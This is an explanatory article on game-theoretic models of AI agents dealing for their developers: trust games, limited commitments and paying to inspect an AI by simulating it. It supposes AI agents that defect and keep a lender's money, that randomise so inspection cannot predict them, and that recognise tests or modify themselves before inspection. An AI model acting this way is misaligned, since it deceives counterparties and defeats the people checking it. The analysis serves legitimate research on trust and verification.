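# Limited commitments by AI developers and their counterparties as a way out of bad equilibria

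## AI systems that act for their makers, and why a deal can fail

A limited commitment is a binding promise that rules out some of a party's options, or that holds only while the temptation to break it stays below a certain level, and leaves the party otherwise free. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Some game theorists have studied such promises as a remedy for a failure that can arise when a company (the developer) sends an AI system to deal on its behalf. The developer and the person on the other side (the counterparty) would both profit from a deal, but the counterparty has no good reason to expect the AI to keep its side, so she refuses.

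Companies already let AI agents negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, though they are still working out how much authority to give the software, according to PYMNTS's trade-press report *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a small market among its own staff in December 2025. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents then bargained with one another without asking anyone for approval, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The deals depended little on trust, since the participants were colleagues who met afterwards and handed over the goods in person. Anthropic conceded that it had not made the market especially adversarial, and added that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people do not exist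 yet. The lack of such frameworks would matter more to strangers dealing in larger sums.

### The loan

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, use a simple example. The developer's AI approaches the counterparty with an investment opportunity. If she lends $100,000, the investment will earn $40,000 in profit. She can trust the AI with the money or walk away. If she trusts it, the AI can cooperate, which means splitting the profit equally, or defect, which means keeping her money. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars and with the counterparty's first, are:

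| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterparty trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Counterparty walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This is a trust game, in which one player can trust or walk away and the other, if trusted, can cooperate or defect. The payoffs represent everything the players care about. The example has no court, no second loan, and no reputation to lose.

A strategy is a player's plan for the game. A pure strategy picks one action for certain, and a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. The cooperation rate, *q*, is the probability that the AI cooperates if trusted. Trusting it earns the counterparty 20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) on average, or 120*q* − 100, which is positive only if *q* is above 5/6, about 83%. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the other player's strategy. The counterparty's best response is therefore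 to trust the AI when *q* is above 5/6 and walk away when it is below. At exactly 5/6 she is indifferent.

If the counterparty trusts the developer with probability *p*, the developer can expect to earn 20*p* by cooperating and 100*p* by defecting. Defecting therefore earns five times as much whenever *p* is above zero.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) recounts that John Nash suggested it in 1951 as a general solution concept for games. In the loan game, if the counterparty trusts the AI with any positive probability, the developer does best only by having the AI defect every time. Trusting would then cost the counterparty $100,000, so she should never do it. She therefore refuses in every equilibrium. The developer then earns nothing whatever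 the AI would have done, so the AI's cooperation rate can be anything from zero up to 5/6, the range in which refusing is still a best response for her. The game has many equilibria, but in all of them there is no loan and both players get zero.

An earlier version of the story shows the same pattern. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) imagined a saver who considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her money. Each side gets $25,000 if all goes well, and Bobble gets $150,000 if it steals. The paper describes the equilibria as ones in which Bobble defects "with high probability", but on those payoffs a one-in-five chance of theft is enough to keep the saver away.

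One outcome is a strict Pareto improvement over another if it makes both players better off. Trust met with cooperation, at (20, 20), is a strict Pareto improvement over walking away, at (0, 0). This makes walking away a bad equilibrium, since both players would prefer a different outcome of the same game but neither can reach it by changing only its own strategy. They end up there even though neither has miscalculated. Caspar Oesterheld, a game theorist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the general point on the podcast AXRP that a very capable agent can still land in a bad equilibrium, because the agents in such an equilibrium are already responding well to their surroundings.

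Good intentions may not be enough either. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that each provide part of a service and choose a quality level from 0 to 7 for their own part. The service is only as good as the weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if the levels are equal. Both agents therefore want nearly what the public wants. But if both choose 7, they get 9 each, and an agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets 10. The other then does better by going to 5, and they keep undercutting each other in this way. The only equilibrium has both at 0, with a payoff of 2 each and a worthless service.

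### Who is playing

The table's columns describe what the AI does, but the player in this model is the developer, who chooses which AI to send. The AI then carries out a fixed policy, which may involve chance. Conitzer and Oesterheld take the same approach when they discuss programs that play games on people's behalf. They apply ordinary tools such as Nash equilibrium to the people who submit the programs, so they don't need to ask how the programs themselves should reason.

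Project Deal gives some evidence that the choice of agent affects the outcome of a deal. Anthropic secretly gave some participants its smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of Claude Opus 4.5. In two trades between the same seller and buyer, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 and Opus sold it for $65. By contrast, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. The experiment involved haggling rather than theft, but the decision that mattered in it was made by whoever picked the model.

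When the developer chooses which AI to send, chance can enter through both the developer's choice and the AI's own behavior. One developer might always send an AI that cooperates five times in six. Another might usually send an AI that always cooperates but, one time in six, send one that always defects. A counterparty who never examines the AI faces the same odds in both cases. The odds may be very different for a counterparty who spends resources to learn how the AI will act before she deals with it (researchers call this simulation), because she can examine the AI but not the developer's decision to send it.

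The loan game also assumes that the developer gets the AI it wanted. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies settings in which people (principals) send machines (agents) to interact for them. It distinguishes failures of control, in which an agent does not act in line with its own principal's preferences, from failures of cooperation, in which the agents do not work well together. The loan falls through even with perfect control, because the AI's obedience is what lets the developer profit from defecting.

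One objection to this model is that advanced AI systems may do some strategic thinking of their own. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovarik et al., 2025) argues that evaluations have to allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason about them. The model can account for part of this. If an AI plans unobserved and then modifies itself before an inspection, the AI that did the planning takes the developer's place in the game, and the counterparty sees the modified system. The distinction between the chooser and the system it chooses fails only if the counterparty can also observe all of the planning.

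### Bargaining and binding oneself

The loan game is a bargaining situation in the broad sense that the economist Thomas Schelling used in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), even though nobody in it makes an offer or a counteroffer. Schelling applied the term wherever one participant's ability to achieve its goals depends to an important degree on what the other decides. The bargaining may be explicit, as in haggling over a price, or tacit, as when one side makes a move and the other interprets it. Sending a particular AI into a negotiation can be a tacit move.

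Schelling was mainly interested in a tactic that looks self-defeating, deliberately giving up one's own options. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. If he merely announces that he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows the seller the bet. At any higher price he would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet, so the seller can now believe him. The bet would fail if he stood to gain more than $5,000 by paying the higher price. Schelling also noted that a negotiator can get the same effect by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, provided the other side can see that they are. Software might suit this role well. Oesterheld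 remarked on AXRP that very credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI than for humans, because people can give an AI any goals and alter its source code.

The standard model of commitment is the Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy. The other, the follower, sees that strategy and plays a best response. How much the leader gains depends on what kind of strategy it can commit to.

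Suppose the developer moves first and can make only pure commitments, meaning commitments to a single action. If it commits to defection, the counterparty walks away and both get zero. If it commits to cooperation, she trusts it and both get 20. The developer therefore commits to cooperation, which removes the bad equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues use this property in their 2024 paper to define a wider class, generalised trust games, in which every equilibrium with pure commitment by the developer is a strict Pareto improvement over every Nash equilibrium of the original game.

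A mixed commitment binds the leader to probabilities instead. The developer can now promise any cooperation rate *q*, and if trusted it earns 20*q* + 100(1 − *q*), or 100 − 80*q*. This falls as *q* rises, so the developer wants the lowest rate at which the counterparty will still trust it, which is 5/6. At exactly that rate she is indifferent, but the follower is usually assumed to break ties in the leader's favour. Without that assumption, the developer would promise slightly more than 5/6. The developer's average payoff is then about 33.3 and the counterparty's is zero.

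| What the developer can bind itself to | Counterparty's payoff | Developer's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A single action | 20 | 20 |
| Any probabilities | 0 | 33.3 |

With the more flexible power, the loan goes ahead but the lender gains nothing. The joint gain is also smaller, 33.3 instead of 40, because cooperation creates a profit while defection only moves money from one player to the other. A counterparty would therefore much prefer a developer that can promise only single actions.

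If the counterparty commits first instead, this does not help her in the game as it stands. Any promise to trust, even with a small probability, gives the other side a reason to defect, and a promise to walk away leaves her with the payoff of zero she already had. She would like to promise to trust cooperative AIs and refuse the others, but she can do so only if she can tell them apart.

Removing randomness on purpose has some precedent. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe work by Deng and Conitzer on "disarmament" in games, in which players take turns verifiably giving up options, and each step encourages the next. This process cannot always reach a good outcome. But if the players can also eliminate mixed strategies, they can always reach cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this more natural for AI, since programmers can commit lines of code that block particular mixed strategies.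 The result applies when both sides take turns giving up strategies, so we can't infer from it what a single promise by one side would achieve in the loan game.

### Kovařík's proposal

The idea of using limited commitments here comes from Vojtěch Kovařík, the first author of both papers on simulation. The 2024 paper shows that, in the loan game, paying to inspect the AI does not help if inspection reveals only the probabilities of its actions. In 2025, Kovařík commented that limited commitments would let the players avoid this problem. The developer might promise never to send an AI that randomises, or the counterparty might promise to get angry and walk away if the AI she inspects is not sufficiently cooperative. He added that these claims should not be hard to formalise and prove, but that the paper does not do so.

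Both promises are much weaker than a promise to cooperate, which would require the developer to pass up an extra $80,000 after receiving the loan. A developer that has promised not to send an AI that randomises may still send one that always defects, and may still choose at random which AI to send. To make the counterparty's promise exact, she has to define "sufficiently" by naming an acceptance threshold *t*, the lowest cooperation rate she will accept after inspecting. In the same discussion, Kovařík also gave a stronger version, in which the counterparty promises both to inspect the AI and to refuse it if it falls short. If she promises only to refuse such an AI, she can still save the inspection fee by not inspecting.

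## Inspecting an AI before dealing with it

A counterparty who has an AI's source code can run a copy in a closed test environment and see what it does before she hands over any money. A lender usually can't test a borrower in advance like this. In a 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues found that such testing can let two parties make a deal that distrust would otherwise prevent, but that the equilibrium in which she refuses remains possible.

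In their model, an inspection costs a fixed amount and reveals the exact action the AI will take. If the AI is going to flip a coin, the inspection reveals how the coin will land. This is pure-strategy simulation. Under this assumption it makes no difference whether the developer chooses at random between an honest AI and a dishonest one, or sends a single AI that randomises for itself, because the counterparty learns the final action either way. (The results change if she can learn only the probabilities.)

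Kovařík and colleagues also assume in their model that the inspection never errs, and that the AI either can't tell whether it is being tested or can't act on that knowledge. They concede that a developer might supply fake source code, change the code after sharing it, or not want to share code that contains trade secrets. They also expect that as AI agents become more capable, it will get harder to keep them from recognizing a test.

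### A $7,000 inspection

Their example is again the saver who might let Bobble's AI manage her money. Bobble now shares some of the AI's code, and the saver can pay a programmer $7,000 to test it. Once she knows what the AI will do, her decision is easy: she trusts it if it will cooperate and walks away if it won't. The option to inspect therefore adds just one row to the payoff table. In thousands of dollars, with the counterparty's payoff first:

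| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterparty trusts without inspecting | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Counterparty walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Counterparty inspects, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Kovařík and colleagues turn any two-player game with finitely many actions into a simulation game by giving one player an extra action, "simulate". If she uses it, the definition assumes that she learns the other player's actual action and plays a best response. She gets the payoff from that response minus the simulation cost *c*, and the other player gets his usual payoff from the same pair of actions. Because she always plays a best response, she can't threaten to turn away an AI that she would profit from trusting. Kovařík and colleagues note that this limits how widely their results apply.

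The option to inspect isn't enough to make Bobble send an honest AI every time. If the AI always cooperated, the saver would get 25 by trusting it blindly and only 18 by inspecting it first, so she would stop inspecting. Bobble could then get 150 by defecting instead of 25 by cooperating. But if Bobble always defected, she would walk away. The only stable arrangement in which she ever inspects is one where both sides are somewhat unpredictable.

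A player randomises between two actions only if both have the same expected payoff, and this determines the exact probabilities. Let *d* be the probability that the AI defects. Trusting blindly gives the counterparty 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d*, or 25 − 125*d*. Inspecting gives her 18(1 − *d*) − 7*d*, or 18 − 25*d*. These are equal when *d* is 7/100. Let *s* be the probability that she inspects, and suppose that otherwise she trusts blindly. Cooperating gives the developer 25 whether or not she inspects. Defecting gives it 150 if she doesn't inspect and nothing if she does, or 150(1 − *s*) on average. These are equal when *s* is 5/6.

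In this equilibrium the counterparty gets 16.25 on average and the developer gets 25, whereas both get zero if she walks away. An honest deal goes ahead 93% of the time. In nearly 6% of cases she catches a dishonest AI and refuses it, and in a little over 1% the AI steals her money. Together they get 41.25, compared with 50 under full cooperation. About two-thirds of the shortfall is inspection fees and the rest is deals that fall through. The counterparty bears the whole shortfall, since the developer would also get 25 under full cooperation.

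The counterparty inspects with probability 5/6 whatever the fee, because that probability depends on the developer's payoffs, which don't include the fee. The AI defects with probability *c*/100, where *c* is the fee in thousands of dollars, so a $1,000 inspection would cut defection to 1%. The counterparty's average payoff in the good equilibrium is 25 − 1.25*c*. At $20,000 she does no better than by walking away, and above that the equilibrium no longer exists. As long as the fee is below $20,000, the developer gains nothing from making its code cheaper to inspect.

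The same method works for the $100,000 loan described earlier. If inspection costs $7,000, the AI again defects 7% of the time and the lender inspects with probability 4/5. The lender's payoff is 11.6 and the developer's is 20. The good equilibrium exists only if inspection costs less than about $16,700.

### What an inspection is worth

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information as the amount the counterparty would gain, on average, from learning the AI's action before making her own choice. It is her average payoff if she could respond to each action as it comes up, minus the most she could get from a single choice made without knowing. In the Bobble game that is:

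25(1 − *d*) − max(25 − 125*d*, 0)

If the probability *d* that the AI defects is below 20%, an uninformed saver would trust it. Inspection saves her from losing $100,000 whenever the AI would have defected, so it is worth $100,000 × *d*. If *d* is above 20%, an uninformed saver would walk away. Inspection lets her find the occasional honest AI, which is worth $25,000 × (1 − *d*). The value of inspection is zero when the AI's behaviour is certain, whether good or bad, and it peaks at $20,000 when *d* is exactly 20%, so no equilibrium involves an inspection that costs more than that.

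A counterparty should always inspect the AI if the information is worth more than the fee, and never if it is worth less. If she inspects only some of the time, the information must therefore be worth exactly the fee. This has been proved for every simulation game. In the example, some risk of defection has to remain, because without it the inspection would not be worth paying for.

### The theorem for trust games

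The good equilibrium does not depend on these particular numbers. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general result (Theorem 5 in the full version of their paper) for generalised trust games, which are games in which both players would gain if the developer could commit to a single action. In these games, lack of trust in the developer is the only obstacle to cooperation.

The theorem's one technical condition is that whenever the counterparty has several equally good responses to one of the developer's actions, the developer gets the same payoff from each of them. If this holds and the inspection cost is below a threshold that depends on the game, there is an equilibrium in which the counterparty inspects with positive probability and both players do strictly better than in every equilibrium of the original game.

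The proof builds this equilibrium much as the Bobble calculation did. It starts from the developer's best public commitment, which in that example is cooperation, and the counterparty's best response, which is trust. Both players prefer this outcome to every equilibrium of the original game, so it can't be one of those equilibria, and one of the players must gain by doing something else. The counterparty is already playing a best response, so the developer must be the one who would gain by switching, for example to defection.

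The developer gains from defecting only if the counterparty doesn't inspect. If she does, defection leaves the developer worse off than cooperation, because cooperation was its best commitment. At some probability of inspection, the developer is therefore indifferent between the two. That probability depends on the ratio of what the developer gains by defecting unseen to what it loses if caught. For Bobble, the gain is 125 and the loss is 25, so the counterparty must inspect five times for every time she trusts without inspecting. If the developer could gain from several alternatives to cooperation, the proof uses the one with the highest ratio.

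The counterparty has to be indifferent as well. Inspecting a cooperative AI wastes the fee, while inspecting one that would defect lets her respond better. The technical condition is needed here. Without it, trusting might also be a best response to the tempting alternative, and then she would learn nothing useful by inspecting. With it, some probability of defection makes her indifferent between inspecting and trusting, and that probability is proportional to the cost. As the cost falls towards zero, so does defection, and her payoff approaches what she would get from full cooperation. The developer's payoff is already at that level. At a low enough cost, both players therefore do better than in every old equilibrium. (Games in which the developer has several equally good commitments need a separate argument, and in some of them the counterparty inspects every time.)

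The theorem doesn't extend to all games. In some, the option to inspect hurts one or both players, and working out whether it helps in an arbitrary game is provably computationally hard.

### The bad equilibrium survives

Even in a generalised trust game, the theorem proves only that a good equilibrium exists. It doesn't guarantee that the players will reach it, because the old equilibrium may still exist.

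Suppose Bobble's AI always defects and the saver always walks away without inspecting. If she inspected, she would pay $7,000 to learn what she already expected. If Bobble sent an honest AI instead, she would still walk away without finding out. Neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, so this is still a Nash equilibrium.

Kovařík and colleagues show that an equilibrium of the game without inspection survives when inspection is added exactly when the value of information in it is no greater than the cost of inspecting. Without inspection, the saver's refusal was stable at any defection rate from 20% to 100%. With a $7,000 inspection, it is stable only at rates of 72% or more, because at lower rates honest AIs are common enough to be worth looking for. With a $3,000 inspection, the range starts at 88%. Cheaper inspection therefore rules out more of the bad equilibria, but the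 one in which the AI always defects survives at any positive cost.

The bad equilibrium persists even when inspection is free, but it is then fragile, because the slightest chance of the AI cooperating by accident would make the saver inspect. Only a subsidy removes it completely. If someone paid her more than the cost of inspecting, she would inspect every time, and Bobble's best reply would be to cooperate every time.

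The outcome therefore depends on what the players expect. A saver who thinks the AI will defect 90% of the time is right to refuse without looking, and Bobble has no incentive to prove her wrong because it gets nothing either way. Both would prefer the other equilibrium, which may help them settle on it, but the model doesn't guarantee that they will.

### What economists know about costly observation

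Economists studying commitment encountered a version of this problem decades earlier. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (Bagwell, 1995) shows that the leader in a Stackelberg game loses its advantage if the follower observes the leader's move with even slight noise.

The result concerns equilibria in pure strategies, and *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) explains the logic. In such an equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do, so if she gets a signal that suggests otherwise, she attributes it to noise and ignores it. The leader therefore can't influence her through its choice of action, and it does whatever is best for it given the response she was going to make anyway. The outcome is the same as if the two had moved at the same time, which in a trust game means they make no deal.

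Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, replaced the noise with a fee that the follower must pay to see the leader's move, which she then sees perfectly. His game has essentially the same structure as the simulation game, with the developer as leader. Várdy showed that in every pure-strategy equilibrium the value of commitment disappears, however small the fee, because the follower won't pay to observe a move she can predict. An always-honest Bobble would have this problem, because nobody would pay to check that it was honest.

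Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, recount that van Damme and Hurkens found in 1997 that noisy games also have a mixed equilibrium, which preserves the value of commitment for the leader as the noise vanishes. Várdy found the same for small observation fees. The good equilibrium in the Bobble game fits this pattern, since the developer gets 25, the same as it would get from a public commitment to cooperate.

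This solution isn't always available, however. Morgan and Várdy studied contests in which two rivals exert effort to win a prize, as when lobbyists compete over a bill. The second rival can pay to see how much effort the first has made. The first has a single best level of effort whatever the chance that the second will look, so it has no reason to randomise. Because its effort is predictable, the second never pays to look, and the first gains nothing from committing, however small the fee. Theorem 5, by contrast, covers only games with finitely many actions, so it wouldn't apply to an AI that could choose exactly how much to steal, from nothing to everything. The contest result is a reason not to assume that the good equilibrium would still exist in that case.

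Commitment works better in what Morgan and Várdy call tournaments, where the second player can pay to see the result of the first player's effort instead of the effort itself. Their example is a long jumper who can see how far her rival has jumped. Luck affects the distance, so the distance is worth knowing even if she could predict exactly how hard her rival would try. If the fee is small enough, she pays to look, and the first player keeps the full benefit of moving first.

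Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that real life is usually more like this, because people are rarely certain about one another's rationality, preferences or beliefs. In their example, two firms choose how much to produce. Chance decides whether the second firm sees the first firm's choice, and the first firm knows only the probability. When that probability is between 2/3 and 3/4, the first firm randomises, and the second gets 10/3 on average if it is informed and 8/3 if it isn't. Outside that range, the first firm's choice is predictable, so being informed is worth nothing. Any doubt about the first firm's choice would make information valuable again, as long as the information could change what the second firm does.

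Some laboratory evidence supports this. Morgan and Várdy's *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (2004) tested observation fees, and Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) tested noisy signals. Huck and Müller had people play four versions of a game similar to one of Bagwell's examples, each with a different signal quality, and found no support for his prediction among experienced players. Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) offers a possible explanation. It shows that a small observation fee destroys the value of commitment in many standard games if the players are fully rational. The value returns in models where players choose better options more often but still make some mistakes, because followers then have a reason to check what the leader did.

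Doubt of this kind could make deliberate honesty stable in the Bobble game. Suppose that one AI in ten defects because of a fault that its developer didn't intend. Even if every developer tries to send an honest AI, the saver gets $15,500 on average by inspecting and only $12,500 by trusting blindly, so she always inspects, and no developer can gain by defecting on purpose. The bad equilibrium would still exist, because she would still walk away if she expected every AI to defect. It would disappear if more than 28% of developers were sure to send an honest AI whatever their incentives, because a $7,000 inspection would then always be better for her than walking away.

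## How an AI that acts at random defeats inspection

The good equilibrium in the Bobble game depends on an inspection that reveals the exact action the AI will take, even if the AI decides by flipping a coin. Such an inspection may not be possible, because an AI can take random numbers from a physical device such as a quantum generator, and nobody can predict those numbers by reading the AI's code or running a copy of it. The most an inspector could learn is how likely the AI is to take each action. Kovařík and colleagues studied this weaker form of inspection in their 2024 paper, presented in May 2025 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They found that under this form of inspection, the $100,000 loan still isn't made.

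In what Kovařík and colleagues call mixed-strategy simulation, the counterparty again pays a fixed cost and then plays a best response, but she learns only the probability of each action the AI might take. If two responses are equally good for her, she picks the one the developer prefers. The developer can send an AI with any cooperation rate from zero to 100%, and can also choose at random among such AIs. The researchers consider this kind of inspection more realistic than one that predicts the outcome of every random choice. However, the counterparty still learns the exact probabilities, while a real tester might see only a sample of the AI's behaviour.

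### Random AIs and random choices of AI

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game of rock-paper-scissors that the developer plays through robots. One robot, Uniform-bot, uses a random number generator to play each move a third of the time. If the developer always sends Uniform-bot, the counterparty learns from mixed-strategy simulation only that each move has a one-in-three chance, which doesn't help her. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the actual move, so she wins every round. Suppose instead that the developer picks at random among Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot, each of which can make only one move. Both kinds of simulation then reveal the move, and she wins every round.

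A developer can also combine these approaches. If it sends Uniform-bot 30% of the time and Rock-bot 70% of the time, rock comes up 80% of the time. An opponent knows at most that figure unless she inspects, in which case she learns which robot she is facing. She can then beat Rock-bot every time by playing paper, but she can only guess against Uniform-bot.

Inspection therefore reveals the outcome of a random choice made by the developer, but not of one made by the AI. Suppose the counterparty in the loan game faces a 50% chance of defection. If the developer tosses a coin to decide between an honest AI and a dishonest one, inspection is worth $10,000 to the counterparty, because half the time she finds an honest AI and earns $20,000. If the developer sends a single AI that tosses the coin itself, the counterparty learns only that it cooperates half the time, and she refuses it, as she would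 have without inspecting.

Randomness makes the bad equilibria harder to remove. A cheap inspection that reveals the AI's exact action rules out some of them, but Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation rules out none, however little it costs. In any equilibrium of the original game, the developer can always send the same AI, built to randomize as that equilibrium requires. The counterparty already expects that AI, so she learns nothing by inspecting it. In the loan game, her refusal remains stable at every cooperation rate from zero to 5/6.

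### How the deal unravels

An inspection that reveals the exact action creates a good equilibrium alongside the old ones, which makes the old ones matter less. If the inspection costs $2,000, the good equilibrium of the loan game gives the counterparty $17,600 on average and the developer $20,000.

Suppose inspection reveals only the probability that an AI will cooperate, and the developer is about to send one that always cooperates. It could instead send one that cooperates 99% of the time. If the counterparty inspects this AI, she will still trust it, because trusting it earns her $18,800 on average and walking away earns her nothing. If she trusts it without inspecting it, she won't notice the change. Either way, the developer gains $800 on average. This wouldn't work under exact inspection, because she would know when the AI was going to defect and would walk away in those cases.

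The developer can repeat this reasoning at 99%, at 98% and so on. The table shows average payoffs in thousands of dollars.

| AI's cooperation rate | Counterparty, if she inspects and then trusts | Developer, if trusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | −2 | 33.3 |

At 85%, the counterparty earns $2,000 on average from the loan, which just covers the inspection. The developer can go below 85%, even though the counterparty then loses money overall, because by the time the counterparty decides whether to lend, she has already paid the inspection fee and can't get it back. Suppose she finds that the AI cooperates 84% of the time. If she lends, she earns $800 on average and ends up $1,200 down. If she walks away, she ends up $2,000 down, so she lends. The lowest rate the developer can choose is 5/6, or 83.3%, where the loan earns the counterparty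 nothing on average.

A counterparty who foresees this won't inspect, because she would only lose the fee. She can still lend without inspecting or refuse, but these are the same options she had in the original game, and she refuses in every equilibrium of that game.

More complicated mixtures don't rescue the deal either. The counterparty treats an AI that cooperates more than 5/6 of the time just as she treats one at exactly 5/6, so the developer has no reason to send the more cooperative one. If she inspects an AI that cooperates less than 5/6 of the time, she refuses it. The developer can profit from such an AI only when she lends blindly, and then it does best with an AI that always defects. So if there is any chance that she will inspect, the developer will send only AIs that cooperate 5/6 of the time or not at all. She breaks even on the 5/6 AI before paying the fee, and she walks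 away from the one that always defects. Inspecting costs her the fee in both cases, so she never inspects. (In any finite game, Kovařík and colleagues show, it is enough to consider a finite number of AIs, though that number can grow exponentially with the size of the game.)

This argument holds for any fee above zero. Even a free inspection would leave the counterparty with an average payoff of zero, because an AI she can inspect works as a commitment by the developer. If inspection reveals only probabilities, the developer can commit to any probabilities it likes, and that kind of commitment leaves her with nothing on average. Kovařík and colleagues likewise compare their model to a Stackelberg game in which the follower must pay to see the leader's mixed commitment.

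Kovařík and colleagues concede that at exactly 5/6, where the counterparty is indifferent, she might refuse to lend to push the developer towards a better AI. They reply that the developer could generally counter this by changing its probabilities very slightly. To recover her $2,000, she would have to hold out for 85%, but once she faces an 84% AI, she does better by accepting it.

The argument also assumes that every developer will exploit this weakness, but some might always send a fully cooperative AI, whatever their incentives. A counterparty who inspects earns $20,000 whenever she finds one, so a $2,000 inspection pays for itself if more than one developer in ten is like this. If one in five is, then in one equilibrium she inspects two-thirds of the time and makes $2,000 on average. The other developers mostly send AIs that cooperate 5/6 of the time, and AIs that always defect make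 up 2% of the total. A modest share of always-cooperative developers can therefore restore lending, though the opportunistic ones gain more from it than the counterparty does.

### When the AI can see what the counterparty does

The loan game is a generalised trust game, so Theorem 5 of the 2023 paper guarantees it a good equilibrium under exact inspection. Mixed-strategy simulation, however, fails in the loan game and in a much wider class of games, as the 2024 paper's Theorem 5.1 shows. The theorem covers any two-player game with finitely many actions in which the counterparty acts first and the AI sees her action before responding. It assumes that the AI never chooses a response if another one would make both players better off. The AI is still free to cooperate, because it need not choose the response that is best for the developer. In these games, adding mixed-strategy simulation never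 creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the game without it. The proof shows that the counterparty does not inspect in any equilibrium, whatever the cost.

The loan game meets these conditions, because the AI has a decision to make only if the counterparty has already trusted it.

The proof starts from the highest payoff that the counterparty can guarantee herself whatever the AI does, which is zero in the loan game. For any AI that the developer might send, she has a best response. Because the AI sees what she does, the developer can adjust its reaction to each of her actions separately. The developer can make the AI as harsh as possible towards all her other actions without changing her payoff from the best response, and then make it harsher towards the best response too, until she gets only her guaranteed payoff. Since the AI never wastes a chance to make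 both players better off, anything that makes her worse off makes the developer better off, so the developer gains by pushing her down to that payoff. She could have had the same payoff without inspecting, so she doesn't pay to inspect.

Much ordinary business has this structure. For example, a supplier paid in advance knows how much the customer has paid before it decides whether to deliver.

### No general test

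Outside this class, whether inspection helps depends on the details of the game. In Theorem 4.2, Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether mixed-strategy simulation introduces an equilibrium better than all the old ones. A fast method for deciding this in every game would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The result holds whether "better" means better for both players, for one of them, for the worse-off player, or by the sum or product of their payoffs.

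The proof turns a known hard problem about networks into a game. The network has two groups of points, with links only between the groups, and the problem is to decide whether it contains *k* points from each group, with every one of the *k* points in one group linked to all *k* in the other. In one part of the game, the players can get 1 each without inspection, but only if the network contains such a set. In another part, they face two identical trust games and must both choose the same one. With inspection, they can always get 1 each there, minus the fee, if the developer picks one of the two games at random and the counterparty inspects every time to find out which. Inspection therefore improves the outcome exactly when the network doesn't contain such a set, so anyone who could tell whether inspection helps could also solve the network problem.

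The trust games in this proof don't unravel the way the loan game does. Their payoffs make the counterparty equally well off whether she trusts a fully cooperative AI or walks away, so even a tiny chance of defection makes her walk away. In the loan game, she gains $20,000 by trusting a fully cooperative AI instead of walking away, and the developer can take all of that gain.

Since no simple rule can cover every game, Kovařík and colleagues looked for particular kinds of game in which inspection helps without any commitment. (They also found some in which unpredictability itself protects cooperation, because it keeps a password secret.)

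### Trusting the AI only partly

In one such game, the counterparty can take less risk in return for less profit. Kovařík and colleagues suggest that she might secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. The taxes reduce the profit, but the AI can steal less. In thousands of dollars, with the counterparty's payoff first:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
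| Counterparty trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Counterparty trusts partly | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Counterparty walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At a cooperation rate of *q*, full trust earns her 120*q* − 100 on average, as in the loan game, and partial trust earns her 35*q* − 25. The two are equal when *q* is 15/17, about 88.2%. She prefers full trust above that rate and partial trust between 71.4% and 88.2%. Below 71.4%, she walks away.

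The developer can again reduce the cooperation rate from 100%, but now it has a reason to stop at 88.2%. If it goes any lower, a counterparty who inspects the AI will switch to partial trust, and the developer's average payoff will drop from 29.4 to about 11.8. At 88.2%, the counterparty still makes a profit of about 5.9 before paying for the inspection, but she could make the same profit without inspecting by choosing partial trust.

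But if she never inspected, the developer would send an AI that always defects, so in equilibrium both sides randomise. When an inspection costs $2,000, the developer sends the 88.2% AI 92% of the time and the one that always defects 8% of the time. The counterparty inspects 31% of the time. When she does, she fully trusts the 88.2% AI and walks away from the other. The rest of the time, she trusts partly without inspecting. Inspecting saves her from a $25,000 loss 8% of the time, so on average it saves her $2,000, exactly what it costs.

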